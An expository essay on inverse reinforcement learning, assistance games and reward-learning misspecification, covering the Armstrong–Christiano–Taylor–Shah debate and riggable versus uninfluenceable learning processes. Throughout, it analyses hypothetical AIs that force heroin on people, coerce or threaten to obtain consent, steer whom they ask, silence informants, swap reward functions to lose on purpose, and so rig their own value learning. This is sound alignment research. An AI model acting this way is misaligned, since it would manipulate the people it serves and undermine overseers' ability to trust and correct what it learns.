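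An AI that checks its plan against this measure therefore gets a warning only if it already believes the third pair. Armstrong also mentions testing whether the person would have behaved differently after $A$ if they had wanted something else. This test would also flag the second row, where the injected person takes heroin regardless of what they want, but not the first row, where the AI believes the person is still choosing freely.

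Armstrong notes that the AI could also model people as seekers of opioid pleasure who lose their rationality when nobody gives them heroin. With his numbers, a person at the feast gets 1/3 when they could have had 1, so withholding heroin overrides their preferences by 2/3. The measure defines overriding well for someone who already knows what the person wants, but it doesn't help the AI find that out.

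### The smoker and the procrastinator

The same ambiguity arises without secret injections. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a universally effective treatment became available. Perhaps he is in denial about the risks, or thinks he would relapse anyway. An AI could suppose that Bob values smoking, or that he doesn't value it but is addicted. Both theories predict that he will keep smoking in a wide range of situations, including many that never happen.

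Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard IRL would not discover Bob's values even from an infinite series of randomly chosen hypothetical situations. People decide between the two theories by drawing on their experience of addiction, which is hard to turn into a formal assumption. The choice matters because an AI that thought Bob valued smoking might offer him cigarettes at random moments.

If Bob did take the treatment, most of us would say he had wanted to quit all along. This inference also needs a bridging law, under which a decision to seek treatment reveals more about Bob than a decision to light a cigarette.

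Other mistakes do show up in the data. Steinhardt and Evans simulated an AI watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. The AI assumed that she was noisily rational, with an unknown amount of noise. After six days of waiting, it was very confident that finishing the task was worth less to her than the effort. When she finished on the ninth day, its estimate of how much she cared about the task went back almost to where it had started, because it now attributed the whole sequence to noise.

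A second AI allowed that Alice might give too much weight to the immediate future, as procrastinators do, and it never became confident that she didn't care. So a better law can help a great deal, but Alice's behaviour gave at least a hint that the first law was wrong, while Bob's gives none.

Choosing whichever law best predicts behaviour can favour one that gets the person's preferences wrong. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. An AI that thinks the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time. An AI that understands the goal could be right every time, but if it makes a few small errors about the plan, it will predict less accurately than the AI that thinks the person enjoys boring tasks.

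More data would help if it included a case where a shortcut to the goal opened up, because the person would take it and so disprove the theory that they love boredom. But an AI that has only records of ordinary days may never observe such a case.

### How much a small error matters

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that an almost correct bridging law does not, in general, give almost correct preferences. This matters because nobody expects a perfect one.

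In their framework, a person with true reward function $R^*$ behaves according to the true law $g$, while the AI assumes a law $f$. The AI looks for a reward function $R_h$ that would produce the observed behaviour if $f$ were true:

$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

They then measure how far $R_h$ is from $R^*$ on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and at 1 they rank them in opposite orders.

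Some errors are harmless by this measure. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) had already shown that a wrong value for β, the reliability of a noisily rational person, leaves the ranking intact. Suppose a hot pot lover has a β of 2 and orders hot pot 88% of the time. An AI that has learned this frequency but assumes a β of 5 will infer that hot pot is better than noodles by 0.4 instead of 1. It underestimates the strength of the preference but gets the direction right. This is compatible with the finding that overestimating β is harmful, because an AI that has seen only one or two dinners hasn't learned the frequency and may mistake a slip for a strong preference.

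Errors about discounting are much worse. If the AI's discount factor differs even slightly from H's, Skalse and Abate cannot guarantee an error below 0.5 on their scale. This holds for all three commonly used models of behaviour, including perfect rationality and noisy rationality.

For example, suppose H values a reward a year from now at 90% of its size. H can borrow 92 now and repay 100 in a year, and H mildly dislikes being in debt, which lowers the loan's value by 1. The loan is worth 92 − 1 − 90 = 1 to H, so H takes it. The AI knows how much H values money but assumes a discount factor of 95%, so it calculates that the money alone is worth 92 − 95 = −3 to H. To explain why H took the loan anyway, it concludes that H enjoys being in debt and values it at 3 or more.

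If H also takes larger loans on similar terms, the AI won't necessarily discover its mistake. It can conclude that H enjoys large debts even more than small ones. The larger the loans, the smaller the error about discounting needed to produce this result.

Skalse and Abate proved a similar result for errors about the effects of H's actions, such as a small mistake about the chance that a treatment works. They also showed that small errors in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. In the restaurant, with β at 2, someone who prefers hot pot by only 0.01 orders it 50.5% of the time, and someone who prefers noodles by the same amount orders hot pot 49.5% of the time. An AI whose figures are off by one percentage point can confuse the two. But a diner who barely cares loses little from the mistake, so this reversal is less alarming than a distance of 1 suggests.

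All these results concern guarantees. They show that a tiny error does great damage for some reward functions, but not how often real people have such reward functions. Skalse and Abate suggest that an AI might avoid the problem by considering fewer reward functions, for example by excluding any on which people enjoy debt for its own sake. It is difficult to do this without also excluding the person's true reward function.

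### Would a few sensible constraints be enough?

A commenter on Armstrong's post about the theorem argued that the degenerate pairs are so absurd that a little common sense should rule them out. The commenter suggested requiring that people are much better than random at getting what they want, that a planner doesn't take too long to compute, and that reward functions are simple. We could also test each pair on obvious examples. That morning, the commenter had picked up a knife in the kitchen and made a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves. The anti-rational pair and the mirror image imply that they would have preferred the stabbing, and the indifferent pair implies that they didn't mind either way.

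Armstrong agreed that excluding any particular reward function is easy, but many others remain, and many of those are simpler than the one we want. He thought that adding enough examples to exclude them would amount to "hand-crafting" the whole of the right reward function. The commenter doubted this, since each example removes whole families of bad reward functions at once, and proposed a scoring rule that combined accurate prediction with simplicity. Armstrong suspected that the constraints would look harder the more explicitly anyone wrote them down, and neither persuaded the other.

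The heroin case gives Armstrong some support. Someone with the compound preference $U(++,-)$ is perfectly good at getting what they want, the planner is quick to compute, and the preference is easy to write down. They would also choose the sandwich over the stabbing. The commenter's constraints therefore remove the absurd pairs but keep the one that leads the AI to force heroin on people.

Another commenter pointed out that sensible constraints can be false. Suppose people's actions, through effects nobody yet understands, make a dystopian future more likely than random actions would. An AI that assumes people do better than random might infer that they want the dystopia.

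Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredient a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about which preferences people are likely to have, or about what counts as acting rationally, that we cannot get from observing behaviour. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. In the feast case, one normative assumption would be that what someone does after a secret injection is no guide to what they want, and it would rule out the first pair.

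People make such assumptions every day when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. By the theorem, they can't have learned to do this from behaviour alone, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share some assumptions to begin with. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong contrasts this with the "intentional stance" of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who treats things as having beliefs and desires to predict their behaviour. Armstrong attributes preferences to people to satisfy those preferences, and the best way to predict someone may not help with that.

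An AI might also examine the process in the person's head that produces their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and think she will win, or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and think she will lose. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. Alice seems to want the money if her algorithm estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above 50%, but she seems to want to seduce Bob if it estimates them from his manner and calls when they are below 50%.

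But the AI can read Alice's algorithm this way only if it knows that one variable stands for the cards and another for Bob's behaviour. It might learn this from the variable names in a computer program, but in Alice's brain it would first have to work out which patterns of activity mean "I will probably win".

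## Would a Bayesian agent manipulate? The dispute over the argument

In the heroin model, the AI forces heroin on H because of what it already believes about H. Armstrong has also made the stronger claim that an AI would manipulate H to change what it learns. In a September 2016 post, *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, he wrote that an AI in an assistance game has the same incentive to do this as any agent whose goal depends on what it learns. If the AI assumes that H is perfectly rational, and can predict and influence H's behaviour, it can force H to confirm, in words or actions, a preference that is particularly easy to satisfy.

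Armstrong didn't expect a richer model of people to remove the pressure, because the AI could steer that model too. He gave the example of an "alief", a habitual attitude that resembles a belief. A visitor who steps onto a glass balcony may be sure it will hold and still react as if about to fall. The concept would be useful to an AI whose only goal was to predict people, but an AI with a stake in the conclusion could use it to pass off a preference as a bias, or the reverse.

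Several alignment researchers objected in the comments, and there was a similar argument in 2020. The main participants accepted that an AI with a bad model of people could do harm, but disagreed about whether an AI that reasons by Bayes' rule could ever have a reason to manipulate the person it is learning from.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, one of these researchers, asked whether Armstrong had ever seen an implementation of CIRL that would behave like this. He thought that if anyone managed to write one, it would look rather silly. In the usual Bayesian set-up, H's preferences are fixed before the AI first acts, and the AI cannot change them. Those preferences cause H's words and actions, which the AI uses as evidence of what H prefers.

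Christiano was willing to assume a badly mistaken model. Suppose the designers wrongly assume that H is perfectly reliable, and therefore that H really likes death if H ever claims to. Suppose also that death is easy to provide and that the AI could easily get H to make the claim. Armstrong's argument seemed to imply that the AI would get H to make it.

Christiano replied that if the AI takes the claim as proof of H's preferences, it must be unaware that its own actions can produce the claim, so it has no reason to try to produce it. If the AI knows that it can make anyone claim to like death, it learns nothing about H's preferences from hearing H say so. He wrote that he "literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior".

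His argument relies on conservation of expected evidence. A Bayesian agent can expect to become more certain, but it cannot expect its belief to move in a particular direction, because it would then have good reason to move the belief now. For every action $a$ open to the AI and every reward function $R$,

$$\sum_{e} P(e \mid a)\, P(R \mid e, a) = P(R)$$

The sum is over the evidence $e$ that the AI might see after acting. It weights each belief the AI might end up with by how likely the AI thinks that outcome is, and this weighted average equals the AI's present belief.

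Armstrong's *learning and manipulating learning* later illustrated the rule with an AI whose reward function depends on a tossed coin that the AI hasn't seen. If the AI looks at the coin, it will become certain of the result, but heads and tails are equally likely, so its average belief in heads stays at 50%. If it can set the coin to heads instead, it knows beforehand that it will end up certain of heads. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) turned this difference into a formal test of learning processes.

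Christiano saw only two ways for an AI to fail the test. Its designers might specify directly how it should respond to each observation, without modelling where the observations come from. Or they might build a model in which the AI's own actions cause H's preferences. He didn't think anyone would do either.

The second case requires the AI's actions to affect how H's preferences change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows H's preference to differ from one round to the next, but if the AI's actions have no part in the change, it can't use them to choose what H will want.

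Armstrong thought that most proposals for learning people's values did make one of these mistakes. He described a delivery robot with the reward function

$$w = I_u u + I_v v$$

where $u$ rewards delivery to H's home and $v$ rewards delivery to H's office. $I_u$ is 1 if H says "home" when asked and 0 otherwise, and $I_v$ is 1 minus $I_u$. If the trip to the office takes more energy, and the robot loses reward for using energy, it will make H say "home" if it can. Christiano called this a strange model. It would be more natural, he said, to treat H's answer as evidence of something H already wanted, and then the robot would gain nothing by forcing the answer.

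He also objected that the rule "anything people say about their preferences is true" was an ad hoc instruction, not a Bayesian model. Armstrong said he meant something more formal, in which the AI assumes that H is perfectly rational and fits a reward function to H's behaviour. This method is Bayesian and always produces a reward function, though usually an overcomplicated one.

Armstrong agreed that an AI with this assumption would consider it impossible to influence what H says, but it could still act just as a manipulator would. Suppose someone points a gun at H and asks H to report being maximally happy. If H complies, most of us would conclude that H is lying. An AI that assumes H is rational would conclude that H really likes being threatened. It could then threaten H to make H happy, without thinking that H's report was false.

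### One set of numbers, three AIs

Jessica Taylor, another participant, tried to clarify the disagreement with a numerical example. The AI assigns a 40% probability to H liking heroin. Giving H a dose is worth 5 if H likes heroin and −5 if H doesn't, and giving none is worth 0. Whichever the AI does, H then says whether they like heroin, and the AI assumes that H answers correctly 80% of the time.

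Taylor's AI uses these assumptions both to predict H's answer and to interpret it. Forcing heroin on H scores

$$0.4 \times 5 + 0.6 \times (-5) = -1$$

so the AI refrains. It would get the same information from H's answer either way.

Taylor stopped there, and the arithmetic in the rest of this comparison is neither hers nor Armstrong's. Her AI expects H to say yes after a forced dose with a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 44%. A yes would raise its belief that H likes heroin from 40% to 0.32/0.44, or about 73%, and a no would lower it to 0.08/0.56, or about 14%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible beliefs average 40%, so the AI can't expect a forced dose to make it more confident that H likes heroin.

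But Taylor's AI wrongly predicts that H will probably still say no after a forced dose, when almost anyone would say yes. Taylor asked whether Armstrong was worried that the AI might notice its bad predictions and replace the model that produced them.

Suppose somebody replaces only the part that makes predictions. The resulting AI, which we can call the split AI, knows that H will say yes after a forced dose but interprets the answer by the old rule. Taylor thought Armstrong might have such an AI in mind and wrote down how it would score an action $a$:

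$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid a) \sum_{w} P(w \mid h, a) \sum_{U} Q(U \mid h, a)\, U(w)$$

$P$ is the accurate model, which predicts H's response $h$ and the resulting state of the world $w$. $Q$ is the old model, which the AI uses to infer from $h$ how likely each utility function $U$ is.

With Taylor's numbers, the split AI is certain that H will say yes, and it knows that a yes will raise its belief to 73%. Forcing heroin therefore scores

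$$\frac{0.32}{0.44} \times 5 + \frac{0.12}{0.44} \times (-5) \approx 2.27$$

and the AI forces it. It doesn't even need to be certain of the answer. Any probability of a yes above 61% is enough to make forcing the better choice.

The split AI violates conservation of expected evidence, because it can predict which way its belief will move. Taylor pointed out that it doesn't match the IRL or CIRL literature and that, as far as she knew, nobody had recommended building it. She wrote that if this was Armstrong's model, he should make clear that he was criticising something other than IRL or CIRL.

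Armstrong disagreed. He replied that his AI, like the one in the heroin model, assumes that H is rational, predicts both of H's reactions correctly, and reconciles them by attributing a compound preference to H. That preference need not involve the AI's action. It could depend on some unrelated event X that happens exactly when the AI forces the dose.

We can build this AI from Taylor's numbers by adding a compound preference, for heroin if and only if somebody has given H a dose. We give this preference a probability of 10% and divide the rest as before, with 36% on H liking heroin either way and 54% on H disliking it either way. Under the compound preference, a forced dose is worth 5 and no dose is worth 0. At this stage, forcing a dose scores −0.40, so Armstrong's AI refrains.

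It then finds two of H's earlier answers in medical records. H said they liked heroin after a hospital gave it to them for pain, but on another occasion, with no heroin in their blood, said they did not like it. If H always likes heroin or always dislikes it, one of the answers was an error, and the chance of this pair of answers is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Under the compound preference, both answers were correct, and the chance is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The probability of the compound preference rises from 10% to 31%, and forcing now scores 0.85.

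With two records of each kind the score is 2.84, and with many it approaches 5. The compound preference can also start below 10%. About 5% is enough with one record of each kind, and 0.02% with five.

| | Taylor's AI | Split AI | Armstrong's AI, after one record of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that H says yes after a forced dose, according to the AI | 44% | 100% | 55% |
| Belief that H would like a forced dose | 40% | 40% | 58% |
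| Average belief it expects to have after forcing one | 40% | 73% | 58% |
| Score for forcing | −1 | 2.27 | 0.85 |
| Action | refrains | forces | forces |

Armstrong's AI obeys conservation of expected evidence throughout. Before it opened the records, it could not expect them to make it surer that H likes heroin, and after reading them, it doesn't expect a forced dose to do so either. It also uses a single model for prediction and interpretation, as Taylor and Christiano thought a sensible AI should.

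Christiano's objection doesn't cover this case. He was right that a coherent Bayesian won't drug H to change its own beliefs, but it may drug H because of beliefs it reached from ordinary evidence and a false bridging law. Conservation of expected evidence doesn't constrain those beliefs.

The result still depends on the scale that the earlier commenter questioned in the heroin model. If a forced dose were worth −1 to someone with the compound preference, Armstrong's AI would not give it, no matter how many such pairs of answers it found.

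Participants in the 2016 discussion did not settle on one description of the AI. Armstrong said he used $P$ only to predict people and $Q$ to work out their preferences from the predictions. Christiano asked why the AI would not use $Q$ for planning as well, if $Q$ also predicts behaviour. He thought an AI with a bad $Q$ would simply perform badly, and that adding a second model would not fix this.

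Armstrong and Christiano agreed that a good $Q$ would be very hard to write. Christiano doubted that anyone could do it, and he advised Armstrong to press this point because it would be a much more direct criticism of IRL. Another commenter had spoken to Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the researchers behind CIRL, and reported that the researchers knew a naive version fails for irrational people. Hadfield-Menell was planning to have the AI consider joint hypotheses about a person's reward function and psychology.

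### Can an assistance game contain a compound preference?

In the original form of CIRL, the reward at each step depends only on the current state of the world and the latest actions of the human and the robot, so a preference about something the robot did many steps ago does not fit. Armstrong acknowledged this restriction in *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, which describes a robot that can start by manipulating the human, for example by drugging them or operating on their brain. The human then pursues one reward function if the robot did this and a different one if it didn't.

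If designers let the reward depend on the whole history, the compound preference becomes legitimate. The human's behaviour then looks like a rational attempt to communicate that preference, and the robot is technically only updating its beliefs. But Armstrong argues that although the robot isn't choosing the human's reward "in theory", "it is choosing it in practice", because whether it takes the manipulative action still depends on which of the two reward functions it expects to satisfy more easily.

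Keeping the reward restricted to the current state would not offer much protection, because that state can include the heroin in H's blood.

One commenter thought the real gap was that CIRL leaves out the human's mental state, since it assumes both players can see the state of the world. To represent manipulation, the model would need a hidden mental state that the robot's actions can affect. This seems a good suggestion, because an AI with such a model could at least consider the hypothesis that heroin changes what H says without making H any better off. Its designers would still have to decide which mental states make H's answers unreliable.

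### The estimator and the actor

The argument resumed in 2020 in the comments on *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* Rohin Shah, who did his doctorate at the research centre that developed CIRL, doubted that drugging H was the optimal policy. He thought the optimal policy depended on how the designers had built the AI.

They might build it from two systems. An estimator assumes that H is noisily rational, updates its beliefs about H's reward function, and at the end calculates the total reward from the whole course of events. An actor with an accurate model of the world tries to maximise that figure. Shah agreed that this actor would deliberately bias the estimator towards easily satisfied rewards such as "the human loves heroin". This design has the same flaw as the split AI, in that the actor has information about H's answers that the estimator lacks.

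Shah could not see why anyone would combine a smart actor with a dumb estimator. He proposed instead a single system that finds the best policy for an assistance game in which H is noisily rational, and that designers then release into the real world, where H does not fit that model. The system might still give H heroin as a test and be misled by the result. But it would not drug H to get a favourable answer, because drugs don't distort answers in the game it has solved.

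Shah also argued more generally that the optimal policy in an assistance game can't rig the learning process. The true reward function is fixed, so the optimal policy must be consistent with conservation of expected evidence, and a policy that rigs the process isn't. He accepted that real people may start to want heroin halfway through. The policy would then no longer be optimal, and its behaviour would depend on how it generalised to a situation outside the game.

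Armstrong answered that manipulation did not need two systems. An estimator doesn't classify "the human loves heroin" as a bias, because that conclusion is satisfactory under the bridging law its designers gave it. The estimator therefore has no conflict with the actor. In a longer reply, he supposed that the estimator and the actor learn at the same time that H says no to heroin beforehand and yes after a forced dose. Once both rate a compound preference as plausible, both select forcing heroin as the best policy, without either having deceived the other.

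Armstrong thought real people would force the AI into even stranger explanations. The right phrasing could probably get H to say yes before the heroin or no after it, and the first might be easier. An AI that assumes H knows their reward function and wants to communicate it must infer a preference that fits all these answers. Armstrong compared this to adding "epicycles on epicycles", the extra circles astronomers once used to make an Earth-centred model fit the observed motions of the planets. The more conditions the inferred preference contains, the more likely one of them is to make something terrible optimal.

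Armstrong argued that Bayesian reasoning made matters worse. A cruder AI could have a rule against drawing conclusions from anything forced on people. A Bayesian AI has to explain what H would say after a forced dose once it can predict the answer, even if nobody ever forces one. But this problem comes from the bridging law, not from Bayes' rule. If the law makes a drugged person equally likely to say yes whatever they want, a Bayesian AI will also learn nothing from the yes.

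### Could H simply tell the AI?

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, thought Armstrong's example suited IRL better than an assistance game, in which H knows that the AI is trying to help and wants it to succeed. If H really wanted a second hit of heroin most, H would try to let the AI know.

Armstrong agreed that this makes assistance games slightly safer, because H can say "don't give me heroin" before anything happens. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* similarly suggests that H could use the first move to indicate which of the two possible reward functions the AI should follow. This would work only if H saw the manipulation coming and could say enough about it in time.

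But Armstrong expected the advantage to disappear with a very capable AI. An AI that can predict H's whole policy already knows when H would object, so it learns nothing new when H speaks. The outcome then depends entirely on how the AI infers H's preferences from that policy. Even if H has ruled out heroin, the AI may notice that people can be pushed into endorsing many things they had wanted to avoid, and choose one that hasn't come up yet.

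### Consent to an operation

In Armstrong's other reply, the AI is not mistaken about H. It knows that an operation would help H, but it is not allowed to operate without H's consent. Most of us would want a surgeon to respect that condition, so it could well be part of H's true reward function. Say the operation is worth 10 with consent and −10 without it, and doing nothing is worth 0.

If H is going to refuse, the AI gets a reward of 0 by leaving H alone and 10 by changing H's mind. It therefore has an incentive to change H's mind, even though it already knows H's reward function exactly. Its belief about that function never changes, so it trivially satisfies conservation of expected evidence.

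In this formula, as in the delivery robot's, what H says determines which outcome is worth more. Christiano's answer to the delivery example was that H's words should be evidence of a preference H already has. This answer doesn't work for consent, because a patient's agreement makes the operation permissible, as well as revealing that it would be good for them. Designers therefore can't remove the AI's incentive to influence what H says without removing the requirement of consent.

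A doctor has the same interest and may properly try to persuade a reluctant patient. Armstrong saw the difficulty as deciding which means of persuasion are acceptable and what counts as genuine consent. If the reward function requires only that H says yes, threats and drugs will satisfy it as well as a good explanation.

### A bad prior or a rigged process?

Shah replied that he had claimed only that an AI with the best policy for an assistance game won't rig its learning, as judged by the prior in that game. He had never meant that such a game is automatically safe. He accepted that the AI may do terrible things if the prior or the update rule is bad, but he saw no reason to expect rigging in particular among all the ways maximising a reward can go wrong. He classed the consent case and the compound preference for heroin as problems with the reward function.

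Shah also agreed that it would be very strange, and probably unsafe, for an AI to consider every possible reward function while assuming that people are rational. He added that assistance games "don't even come close" to dealing with the problem when people acquire new preferences.

A bad model of people can do damage without any manipulation. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied a robot that helps someone who doesn't yet know what they like and has to find out by trying things. They point out that methods which assume people choose almost optimally can fail here. A diner may order hot pot just to see what it is like, and a robot that makes this assumption will take the order as evidence that the diner already likes it.

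Shah still favoured the single system in a TalkRL podcast interview in April 2022. He compared "reward learning", in which one module works out what the human wants and another acts on it, with "assistance", in which a single module does both. In his example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't say which filling she wants. An assistive robot can plan to make the crust now, wait for her to come home, and then ask.

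In Shah's formal version of reward learning, the first module finishes before the second starts, so the second cannot influence the first's result. The 2020 actor could manipulate the estimator only because the estimator was still updating while the actor was acting.

The advantages Shah listed for assistance were better planning, more relevant questions, and the ability to learn from people while helping them. He did not list protection against a false model of the human. This fits his position in 2020, since Armstrong's AI also plans and learns in a single module, and it still forces heroin on the person.

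Some later claims for assistance games are broader. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) says these games resolve drawbacks of training on human feedback, including incentives for deceptive behaviour. An AI rewarded by people's ratings can gain by deceiving the raters. In an assistance game, its reward comes from the goal it shares with the human, H, and deceiving H about its work doesn't change that goal. This is an advantage, but it doesn't help H if the AI has misidentified the goal, or if H's consent is part of the goal.

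Armstrong accepted that an AI can't rig its learning if its prior and its updates concern things beyond its influence. He doubted that designers would always recognise when this was so. For example, they might give an AI a prior of 50% for "people want cake" and 50% for "people want death", and have it update on whatever the programmer says. If the programmer's word settles the question, and death is easier to provide than cake, the AI has a reason to make the programmer say "death", even though the prior and the update rule look ordinary.

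## Learning processes that the AI can steer, and those it cannot

If designers write down exactly how an AI gets from its observations to a reward function, they can check whether the AI has a reason to steer the result. In 2020, Armstrong and colleagues proposed two formal conditions for such a learning process. The weaker one rules out steering on average and the stronger one rules it out altogether, but the learning process of an AI that forces heroin on someone can satisfy both.

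### Cake or death

Armstrong had described the problem years earlier in the post *Cake, or death!*. In his example, an AI thinks it equally likely that it should provide cakes or deaths. It can produce one cake or three deaths, and each item is worth 1 if it is the right kind. Before it starts, it can, without penalty, ask its programmer which is right, and the answer will remove its uncertainty.

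The first version of this AI judges the future by its present, divided values, under which a cake and a death are each worth 0.5. If it doesn't ask, it produces three deaths, worth 1.5. If it asks, it will make either one cake, worth 0.5, or three deaths, worth 1.5, for an average of 1, so it doesn't ask.

Designers can fix this by having the AI judge each outcome by the values it will hold when that outcome occurs. A cake is worth 1 after the answer "cake", and three deaths are worth 3 after the answer "death". Asking then brings 2 on average, so the AI asks. But if the AI predicts that the programmer will say "cake", asking brings only 1 while not asking still brings 1.5, so it avoids the question.

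The flaw is that the AI's values change when it hears the answer, but not when it finds out what the answer would be. One commenter noticed that the problem seems to disappear if a possible world specifies what would happen under every strategy the AI might choose, not just the one it does. An AI that knew the programmer would say "cake" would then already know which kind of world it was in.

### Two conditions

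Armstrong and colleagues define an environment in much the same way. An AI takes $n$ actions and makes an observation after each one, producing a complete history $h = a_1 o_1 \dots a_n o_n$. An environment μ gives the probability of each possible next observation after any partial history and action, so it also describes what the AI would have seen if it had acted differently. The AI has a prior ξ over environments, and each reward function $R$ scores a complete history.

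A learning process ρ is any rule that assigns a probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ to each reward function R once the history h is complete. This definition is deliberately broad enough to include an AI that writes "death" on the ground and takes what it has written as the truth.

A process is uninfluenceable if it depends only on facts about the environment. There must be a rule η that says how likely each reward function is in each environment, such that

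$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

The AI uses the history to infer which environment μ it is in, and η maps that environment to a reward function. The AI's actions can affect how much it learns about μ, but they cannot change μ.

The weaker condition concerns only averages. Let $e_\rho(h)$ be the average of the candidate reward functions after history $h$, weighted by their probabilities. A process is unriggable if, from any point $h_m$ that the AI might reach,

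$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h)$$

is the same for every policy π. This is conservation of expected evidence, applied to reward functions. If some choice of policy changes the sum, the process is riggable.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. This is because the AI's beliefs about the environment obey conservation of expected evidence whatever the AI does, and η turns those beliefs directly into beliefs about rewards.

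### Asking a parent

The paper's main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the banker reward function yields 10 and the doctor reward function yields 1. Each parent would say either "banker" or "doctor", which makes four possible environments. The child's way of learning stays the same throughout, but its formal properties depend on what the child believes about the parents:

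| The child's prior | Chance of hearing "banker" from the mother | Chance of hearing "banker" from the father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations are equally likely | 50% | 50% | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | riggable |

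If the parents agree, their shared opinion is a fact about the environment, and the child can discover it by asking either of them.

If all four combinations are equally likely, the child can't expect a better answer from one parent than from the other, but no fact settles which career is right. A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain about banking, whether the father would say "banker" or "doctor". The rule η can produce that certainty only if it gives banking a probability of 1 in both environments. By the same reasoning, if the child hears "doctor" from the father, η must give medicine a probability of 1 even in the environment where the mother would say "banker". No rule can give both careers a probability of 1 in the same environment.

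In a comment on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020), Ryan Carey suggested a comparison with treatment effects. Roughly, an uninfluenceable process is like a treatment that affects no patient, and an unriggable one is like a treatment whose average effect is zero. When the parents disagree, the choice of parent changes the child's career completely, but changes in opposite directions cancel out.

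With the third prior, the child picks a career by choosing which parent to ask, and asks the mother because that yields 10 rather than 1. This requires no threats or drugs. *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility* describes a world in which 100 people called Harry would answer "cake" and one person called Gertrude would answer "death". An AI that finds deaths easier to provide has good reason to find Gertrude and ask her.

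Even a careful procedure can be riggable. In *learning and manipulating learning*, an AI meets two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. It has to become 99% sure which guard is truthful, ask that guard whether people want cake or death, and accept the answer. Suppose it is 98% sure that one guard is the truthful one, expects that guard to say "cake", and would find death easier to provide. It could stop investigating so that it never has to accept the answer. Or, before it reaches 99%, it could take control of the guard and force them to say "death".

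A small change in an AI's abilities can also make its learning riggable. Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that asks a user for a secret password and gains reward when the user enters it correctly. If the algorithm can send only one fixed message, it can't affect whether the user knows the password. According to *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, the process becomes riggable once the algorithm can send any message, because it can then tell the user the password.

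### Turning an unriggable process upside down

An AI may still have an incentive to interfere with a learning process that it can't rig. In the paper's chess example, a coin toss decides whether the AI plays white or black, and it normally gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. Whether or not it swaps them, there is a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the AI will swap them, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

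*Uninfluenceable agents* points out that an AI may also randomise its preferences when the real learning process is slow or incomplete. Suppose an AI has to cook for H tonight, can't reach H, and thinks H is equally likely to prefer hot pot or noodles. Either dish has an expected value of 0.5. If its learning process allows it to toss a coin and adopt the result as H's preference, it can cook the dish the coin picks, which will be worth 1 by its own standard. The toss is fair, so this doesn't violate the condition, but H is no more likely to get the preferred dish.

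*Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* gives a further case, in which one remark is about both values and facts. An AI thinks providing cake and providing death are equally likely to be right, and it gets one attempt at either. One task is easy and the other succeeds only 10% of the time, but the AI doesn't know which is which, so its expected score is 0.275. It then overhears someone it trusts say that the right task is the hard one. It still thinks both tasks are equally likely to be right, but its expected score is now at most 0.1. Armstrong concluded that the AI would rather have silenced the speaker.

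Commenters objected that this was simply bad news, which a Bayesian has no reason to avoid. Armstrong answered that an AI that is still learning its values doesn't conserve expected evidence about such mixed statements unless its designers ensure it does. He proposed requiring the AI to already believe any statement it knows it would believe after hearing it. An uninfluenceable process satisfies this requirement automatically, because the AI learns about values and facts through a single set of beliefs about the environment.

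### How close the two properties are

Armstrong and colleagues proved that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart if we may change the set of environments. The counterpart gives the AI the same observations with the same probabilities, and the same average reward function after every history, so it leads to the same optimal behaviour.

*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates this with a ghost that possesses whichever parent the child asks and gives its own opinion, which is equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor". The child would hear each answer as often as when all four combinations of the parents' opinions were equally likely, but now the ghost's opinion alone determines the child's career.

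The paper also gives a solution without a ghost, which keeps the four environments but uses stranger reward functions. Write $R_B$ for the banker reward function and $R_D$ for the doctor one. If both parents would say "banker", the child's reward function is $\frac{3}{2}R_B - \frac{1}{2}R_D$, and if both would say "doctor", it is the reverse. If they disagree, it is an equal mixture. A child who hears "banker" from the mother thinks it equally likely that the father agrees or disagrees, and so averages the two cases:

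$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D\right) = R_B$$

The child ends up with the banker reward function, exactly as before, and the other three answers work out in the same way.

The theorem doesn't rule out bad behaviour. The chess process also has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same optimal behaviour, so the AI would still swap its reward functions and lose on purpose. It would be unable to change the facts it was learning, but nobody would have wanted it to learn them.

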